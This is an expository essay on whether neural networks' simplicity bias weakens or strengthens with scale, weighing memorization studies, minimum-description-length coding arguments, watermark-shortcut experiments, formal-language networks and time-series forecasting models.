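Current tests of language models by compression mostly use the raw score on new text. Tan and colleagues ran Uncheatable Eval on 7,000 text samples from July 2026, taken from fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. The best overall score was 6.00%, by Google's Gemma-4-31B, and Llama 2 7B scored 7.59%. Across all 80 models, the pooled compression rate roughly followed

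rate (%) = 3.200 *P*^(−0.290) + 5.328,

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions. Models that compressed technical text better also tended to do better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with a rank correlation of −0.884 between compression rate and accuracy.

According to this formula, going from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters lowers the rate from about 7.7% to 6.5%. At 2 bytes per parameter, the larger model has 54 GB of extra weights, so it would need to encode about 4.8 TB of similar text before its total became shorter than the smaller model's. Tan and colleagues leave out the weights, which is sensible for their purpose of finding which model predicts best.

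*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) also leaves out the weights, but it accounts for the computation needed to run the model. It subtracts a constant from the bits saved per token, then divides the result by the logarithm of the number of operations per token. Models of different sizes from the same series then get nearly the same score. This penalizes large models for the computation they need to run, regardless of what they have stored.

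A raw score on new text provides some evidence about memorization. Storing random labels and phone numbers that never recur saves no bits on new text, so a model can't get a good score that way. Larger models generally score better, so any useless items they have stored can't have done enough harm to outweigh their other advantages.

But the score doesn't measure how much a model has memorized. One model could store millions more phone numbers than another and still have the same score. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that larger models memorized a greater share of their training text, but that the rate varied widely between model families and a more capable model didn't necessarily memorize more. The score also doesn't separate general rules from recurring facts, because both help to predict new text.

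The text also has to be new to the models. Tan and colleagues can't rule out that some models had trained on copies of it, and models released later may train on it too. They keep collecting new samples because the test would otherwise increasingly measure how well models compress text they were trained on.

### The four test cases under the three scores

Storing a random wrong label saves no bits on new data, so it doesn't improve the raw score and may worsen it by disturbing other predictions. The adjusted score adds nothing for the stored label if it counts every weight as 2 bytes, because the network stays the same size. If the code for the weights depends on their values, the label adds bits to the model. Storing the label improves only the score on training data, by up to 6.64 bits in the earlier example, and counting the bits that store it cancels this gain.

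A model that has memorized the phone number on the lost-dog notice saves about 23 bits when it compresses that notice again. This saving disappears once the count includes the 23 or more bits used to store the number in the weights. The stored number makes no difference on new text unless it appears there.

Storing "went" saves about ten bits each time the word appears in new text, so it improves the raw score. If the 25-bit entry uses the capacity of seven parameters, which take up 110 bits, the savings offset those bits after about 11 uses, and almost any novel uses the word more often than that.

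What a model learned from "criteria" improves its raw score on new text if it helps predict other words of the same kind. A model that has learned the "-on" to "-a" rule saves 20 bits the first time "phenomena" or "automata" appears. The raw score doesn't count the 40 bits for the rule. A two-part code does, but the savings exceed them by the third such plural. A model that has stored only the word "criteria" saves bits only when that word appears again.

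## What "simplicity bias at scale" can mean

When a network stores an exception such as "went", the hypothesis gets longer but the total code length gets shorter. Larger networks store more of these exceptions. One can therefore argue that simplicity bias weakens as networks grow, if one looks only at hypothesis length, or that it strengthens, if one looks only at total code length.

The argument for weakening goes like this:

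1. Larger models memorize more of their training data.
2. Memorized content lengthens the hypothesis.
3. Simplicity bias is a preference for short hypotheses.
4. Therefore, simplicity bias weakens with scale.

The argument for strengthening is shorter:

1. Larger models give shorter total codes.
2. A solution is simple if it gives a short total code.
3. Therefore, simplicity bias strengthens with scale.

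The two conclusions are compatible because "simplicity" means a short *L(H)* in one and a short total, *L(H)* + *L(D|H)*, in the other. Both arguments also use the models that training produces as evidence of what the training procedure is biased toward, and that inference can fail even if all the premises are true.

### Do larger models memorize more?

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave language models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Larger models did so more often, and the rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor.

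Newer experiments confirm the trend on data without patterns. Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, some far more common than others, and counted a sequence as memorized once the network predicted 90% of its digits. By this rough measure, capacity was 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* gives about 3.6 bits, but its networks trained until they could store no more, whereas the rarest sequences in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment appeared only about 40 times.

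Larger networks also needed fewer repetitions to memorize a sequence. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The networks had therefore learned a general method of storing sequences as well as the original sequences themselves.

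With real text, tests of word-for-word recall also pick up passages that are simply predictable. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* counts a continuation as memorized only if it is much more likely after its original opening than after other openings. In two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, the number of memorized passages by this measure rose with model size, but their share of all recalled passages generally fell.

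Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use a stricter test, which counts a string as memorized only once the model predicts it better than the model ever could after training on everything else. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an artificial language and followed three strings of different frequency. The model memorized the most frequent string first by a recall test, after 6 passes through the data, but last by the stricter test, because it could learn most of that string from other strings.

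How much a model memorizes also depends on the amount of training data. *How much do language models memorize?* measures how many fewer bits a model needs to encode a training passage than a reference model does, and finds that these savings rise with the number of parameters and fall as the training set grows. If the training set is small enough for every model to hold, model size makes little difference to how much is memorized in the end. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, models of every size memorized the examples they had no way to predict, and the larger ones differed mainly in doing so faster.

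Better retention may explain some of the growth. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that further training and weight decay cause less forgetting in the lower layers of larger models.

The first premise of the weakening argument therefore holds when the models share a training set that is too large for the smaller ones to memorize. It concerns the total amount memorized, and the evidence doesn't show that memorization makes up a growing share of what models learn.

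### Does memorized content lengthen the hypothesis?

A code that uses 2 bytes for every weight doesn't get longer when the model memorizes a phone number, but a code whose length depends on the weights' values generally does.

Even under such a code, the model that has memorized more may be the shorter hypothesis, because the stored items are only part of the hypothesis. Suppose a small network uses 700 bits for a clumsy approximation to a rule and 100 bits for exceptions, while a larger network uses 400 bits for the exact rule and 250 for exceptions. The larger network stores more than twice as much about exceptions, but its hypothesis is 650 bits long instead of 800. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks have shorter requential codes at equal loss, which is some evidence that this can happen, although those codes may leave out many exceptions.

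### Is a short total code what "simple" means?

The strengthening argument starts from a claim that is true only for some codes and amounts of data. If the weights are counted, the largest model that Delétang and colleagues tested would need several terabytes of text to give a shorter total code length than a model a tenth of its size. If the weights are not counted, larger models usually give shorter codes for new text, but those code lengths cover only the data and don't measure the length of the hypothesis.

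Defining simplicity as a short total code follows the MDL principle, but it makes simplicity a property of a model and a data set together. The same network may be simple for a large collection of English text but not for a few pages of it.

The definition can also make the explanation of generalization circular. A prequential code length is the sum of a learner's losses on examples it hasn't yet trained on. If "simplicity bias" means a tendency to give short prequential codes, then saying that networks predict new examples well because of their simplicity bias only restates that they do. A two-part code avoids this problem because it measures the hypothesis separately, and the hypothesis is fitted only to the training data.

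### One preference, different hypotheses

A learner's preference for simplicity is the rate at which it trades bits of hypothesis against bits of data. Zhu and Srebro write this rate as the factor λ in λ·*L(H)* + *L(D|H)*. The length of the hypothesis the learner ends up with depends on the data and the available hypotheses as well as on λ.

Marty and colleagues work out the effect of the amount of data for λ = 1. On average, the total code length for *N* labels is

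*L(p)* + *N* × (*H* + *D(p)*),

where *L(p)* is the length of predictor *p*, *H* is the unavoidable randomness per label, and *D(p)* is the number of extra bits per label that *p* needs because its predictions aren't perfect. *H* is the same for every predictor, so the best choice minimizes *L(p)* + *N* × *D(p)*. A longer but more accurate predictor B replaces A when *N* exceeds

(*L(B)* − *L(A)*) / (*D(A)* − *D(B)*).

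Suppose three predictors are available. A is 100 bits long and wastes 0.30 bits per label, B is 400 bits long and wastes 0.10, and C is 2,000 bits long and wastes 0.02. These per-label figures exclude the unavoidable randomness in the labels.

| Labels | Total with A | Total with B | Total with C | Length of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 2,020 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 400 |
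| 100,000 | 30,100 | 10,400 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The switches come at 1,500 and 20,000 labels. The chosen hypothesis becomes 20 times longer even though the preference for short codes stays the same.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. If a small network can hold only 500 bits, it will stay with B at 100,000 labels, while a larger network moves to C. The small network has the shorter hypothesis because the better one, C, does not fit. Pan and colleagues' small networks were limited in this way and had not learned facts that appeared hundreds of times in their training data.

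Huang and colleagues describe a case with an exact solution. A network of width *N* learns several regression tasks at once, and the usefulness of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount of error the feature removes. The best network keeps the *N* most useful features. Suppose three tasks make up 80%, 19% and 1% of the data, and the *j*-th feature of each removes 1/*j*² units of error. Twelve features of the two more common tasks are then more useful than any feature of the rare one. A network of width 12 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, while a network of width 13 learns its first feature. The ranking of features is the same for both networks, but the wider one keeps more of them. In experiments with 32 tasks, the networks' losses matched this prediction, and training for up to ten times longer didn't improve them.

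The conclusion of the weakening argument therefore doesn't follow from its premises. Larger models could memorize more, and be longer hypotheses, without any change in the learner's bias.

### Equal loss, equal data or growing data

Comparing models at equal loss comes closest to the usual definition of simplicity bias, which concerns the choice among solutions that fit equally well. If a larger network reaches the same loss with a shorter hypothesis, its solution is simpler. Qiu and colleagues made this comparison, but they took the larger networks from an early stage of training.

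With equal data, both networks train to the end on the same examples, and the larger one usually stores more and has a lower training loss. Its extra bits may shorten the encoding of the data by more than they lengthen the description of the model, so one has to compare total code lengths before calling it needlessly complex.

Developers usually train larger models on more data. More data should lead to longer hypotheses even if the preference for simplicity stays the same, because a longer hypothesis can save bits on more labels. A rising total, such as the one Qiu and colleagues measured with 20 tokens per parameter, is therefore not evidence of a weaker preference.

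The amount stored about a typical example may not rise at all with scale. *How much do language models memorize?* tested how well one can tell from a model's loss on an example whether that example was in its training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about as good as guessing. A model with 124 million parameters and 13.6 million training examples scored 0.53. A model about 12.6 times larger, with 12.6 times as many examples, scored 0.55. When the larger model trained on only a ninth as many examples, the score was 0.96. Memorization per example would therefore rise sharply if only the model were scaled up, but would barely change if the data were scaled up with it.

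### Networks that learn to use watermarks

In a March 2026 study, Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch from one solution to another at the points a two-part code predicts. They used a version of Colored MNIST, a set of colored pictures of handwritten digits. Each image is labeled "high" if the digit is 5 or more and "low" otherwise. In some versions, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. The images form two groups, one with "high" images in red and "low" ones in green, and the other with the colors swapped.

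Some versions also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each group has its own bank of random patterns, and each image has one from its group's bank. No rule connects the patterns to the groups, so a network has to memorize which patterns belong to which group.

One experiment had no watermarks, and three quarters of the images belonged to the same group. A network that used only color could get 75% of the labels right, which leaves about 0.81 bits per label to encode. The digit's shape gave the label exactly but was harder to learn. The calculation predicts that a network will rely on color when it has few examples and on shape when it has many.

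In another experiment, the groups were equally large, so color alone did not help predict the label. The researchers reversed 15% of the labels, so encoding each label with a network that used only the shape still took about 0.61 bits. Each group had 50 watermark patterns. A network that had memorized them could identify the group and combine it with the color to get every label right, including the reversed ones. Like "went", the patterns are arbitrary but recur. A plain list of one group's 50 patterns takes about 1,390 bits, so adding it to a hypothesis that already covers the shapes would shorten the total description after about 2,300 labels.

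A plain list doesn't reflect how hard the patterns are for a network to learn, so Marty and colleagues estimated the lengths from training runs. For each feature, they shuffled all the others so that only that feature could predict the label. They trained networks on more and more of this data and took the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the length of the predictor. The loss on ordinary test images gave the number of bits per label. They also included partly trained predictors, which are shorter but less accurate, and found the shortest total length for each amount of data.

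Separately, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on ordinary data sets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled each feature among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The switching point was the amount of data at which shuffling the new feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

The predicted and observed switching points agreed closely in both experiments. Their correlation was 0.976 across many versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns. According to the formula, a larger bank of patterns should delay the switch to watermarks. (A figure caption in the paper contradicts the text by giving the opposite direction.) The networks switched gradually from one feature to the next, whereas in the calculation they switch all at once.

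This is good evidence that networks adopt more complex solutions, including memorized ones, as data accumulate. With enough examples, the networks largely relied on the watermarks instead of the digit's shape, even though only the shape would still work on images with unfamiliar patterns. Marty and colleagues note that when there are very few examples, memorizing them can be the shortest description available. More data can therefore make memorization more or less worthwhile, depending on what there is to memorize.

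The evidence that networks minimize description length is weaker. In this study, a predictor counts as short if a network learns it from few examples. So a learner that used whichever feature it had learned so far would switch in about the same places, without preferring hypotheses because they are short.

Marty and colleagues also used only one size of network, so their results don't show whether the preference changes with scale. A similar experiment could test this. For a learner with factor λ, the switching point is λ times the value for λ = 1. If the formula with λ = 1 predicts a switch from A to B at 1,500 labels and a network switches at 3,000, the network behaves as if λ were 2. A stronger bias in larger networks would make them switch later. But the lengths of A and B would have to come from one fixed code. If the researchers estimated the lengths from training runs at each size,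 they would also get a shorter length for B when a network learned B faster, and the change in the network's behavior would look like a change in the code.

### Short solutions that training misses or abandons

Experiments with artificial languages give more direct evidence against treating trained networks as minimizers of description length. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) used strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They hand-built a small recurrent network, a type that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. It counts the a's, subtracts the b's, and is correct for strings of any length.

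They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the penalties on the weights and the rules for when to stop training. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 but failed at 73, where it began to predict the end of the string one symbol too early. Its loss on the training strings was almost identical to that of the hand-built network, but its total code was about 5,900 bits long, compared with 3,900 for the hand-built one, and nearly all of the difference was in the weights.

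The usual penalties on large weights didn't favor the hand-built network, even though it has the shorter description. Many of its weights are 127, a number that is short to write but incurs a large penalty when squared. With a standard penalty on squared weights, it scored about 37,000, while the trained network scored 42 (lower is better). Such penalties measure the size of the weights rather than their description length, although they are often described as favoring simplicity.

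Lan and colleagues also changed the weights of the hand-built network in random directions and found that none of the neighboring networks had a shorter total code. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any small random change turns round numbers into fractions with longer codes. A network with round weights therefore tends to have the shortest code in its neighborhood whether or not it is correct.

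Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent, the standard training method, from networks that already solved the task. The table shows the results without a penalty on the weights.

| Language | Weights before training (bits) | Weights after training (bits) | Saved on the training strings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 274 | 5,524 | 2.85 |
| a's, then as many b's and c's | 599 | 20,043 | 1.24 |
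| Matched parentheses | 148 | 4,876 | 0.25 |

Training made the code for the weights 20 to 33 times longer and shortened the code for the data by at most three bits. No learner that minimized the total length under this coding scheme would do that. Penalties on the weights didn't prevent it.

The result depends heavily on how the code treats small changes to the weights. It writes each weight as a fraction, so 1 takes 7 bits and 1.003 takes 43. Gradient descent changes many weights slightly, which makes the description much longer even if the network behaves almost as before. The loss on test strings rose by about 0.2 percentage points at most. Rounding the weights might recover a short description of nearly the same network. The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't minimize this particular description length, but not that trained networks have no short description.

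The network trained by Lan and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Rounding would not make a network that fails at 73 count correctly, so training had produced a different solution, not just an unrounded version of the correct one.

Minimizing description length doesn't guarantee an exact solution either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, Abudy and colleagues started an evolutionary search from a correct network of 579 bits. When the search minimized total code length, it replaced this network with a 327-bit one whose code for the test strings was 2% longer than the optimum. The shorter network needed only about nine more bits to encode the training strings, so its total was smaller. In the worst cases that Zhu and Srebro constructed, choosing the shortest total code leads to much worse predictions than the best available rule.

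All these networks were tiny, and neither study varied their size, so the results are evidence about whether training favors short weights at all, but not about how any such preference changes with scale.

### Flexible models with a soft preference

A more favorable view is that large networks can represent very complex solutions but have a soft preference for simple ones, which makes complex solutions less likely without ruling them out. Micah Goldblum and colleagues defend this view in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), as does Andrew Gordon Wilson in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025).

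A learner can become more flexible without changing its preference for short descriptions. Suppose it may fit a curve using polynomials of any degree up to 15, and each coefficient takes 20 bits to describe. If the points lie near a straight line, further coefficients save only a few bits each, so the learner leaves them out. If the points follow a parabola, a third coefficient may save hundreds of bits, so the learner includes it. Raising the limit from degree 15 to degree 100 makes the learner far more flexible but changes neither choice.

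On this view, a large network memorizes exceptions because the data contain them and fitting them lowers the training loss. It can still learn a simple rule wherever one is enough, so memorizing exceptions doesn't mean its simplicity bias is weak. This is a good reply to the argument that the bias weakens with scale, but by itself it only shows that memorization can grow while the bias stays the same.

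A soft preference for simplicity also fits some of the evidence from artificial languages. Abudy and colleagues measured the description length of the network's weights, but the preference could apply instead to the function the network computes. In their experiment, that function hardly changed while the weights became much longer to write down. The network that failed at 73 is still a counterexample in one respect, because a short counting rule was available and ordinary training didn't find it.

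### Simpler forecasts from larger models

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that the preference itself grows with model size. They tested Chronos, a family of models that forecast series of numbers such as electricity use. Chronos divides the range of possible values into small intervals and predicts the next interval much as a language model predicts the next token.

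The researchers gave the models the start of a series, either a straight line or a single wave, and two possible continuations. The simple one continued the pattern. The complex one added waves, and the researchers measured the added complexity by counting the bits needed to specify each new wave's frequency, height and starting point. For example, if these took 4, 3 and 3 bits, two extra waves would make the continuation 20 bits more complex. The researchers recorded how often a model gave the simple continuation the higher probability.

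The two continuations were identical by design when the difference was zero bits, so every model chose the simple one half the time. When the difference was very large, the complex continuation plainly broke the pattern, and every model almost always chose the simple one. At intermediate differences, the largest Chronos model chose the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller Chronos models did.

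This test measures the simplicity of the forecast. Yu and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe the added waves, not the bits in the weights or the total code length of any data set. A large model could be a very long hypothesis, full of stored exceptions, and still tend to produce simple continuations of a new series.

Better forecasting could also produce this result. The simple continuation follows the pattern in the series so far, so a model that recognizes the pattern more reliably will give it a higher probability even without a stronger bias toward simplicity. The researchers tried to keep both continuations plausible by adding noise and letting traces of the extra waves appear in the earlier part of the series. They reduced both as the difference in bits grew, so the shape of each model's curve doesn't depend on complexity alone, although comparing models at the same difference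 is still fair. A better test would include series whose earlier part clearly supports the complex continuation. A better forecaster should choose that continuation more often, while a model with only a stronger bias toward simplicity would choose it less often.

### What each claim needs

The table lists what "simplicity bias at scale" can mean, related claims about size, and the measurement that would support each claim.

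| Claim | Quantity that would support it | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models memorize more | Bits saved on training examples compared with a model that never saw them | Training data, number of passes and reference model |
| Larger models memorize more of each example | The same savings, divided by the number of examples | Ratio of data to parameters |
| Larger models are more complex hypotheses | *L(H)*, in a code that depends on what the weights contain | Code for the weights, training data and amount of training |
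| Larger models find simpler solutions that fit equally well | *L(H)* at the same loss | Loss, source of the data and code for the weights |
| Larger models describe the data more briefly | *L(H)* + *L(D\|H)* | Data set, its size and both codes |
| Larger models learn with fewer errors along the way | Prequential code length | Data, their order and what the sender and receiver share |
| Training prefers short hypotheses more strongly in larger models | λ, estimated from the amount of data at which the learner switches between known solutions | The solutions and their lengths, with every model able to learn each of them |
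| Larger models prefer simpler outputs | How often the simpler of two continuations gets the higher probability | The context, the two continuations and how well the context supports each |
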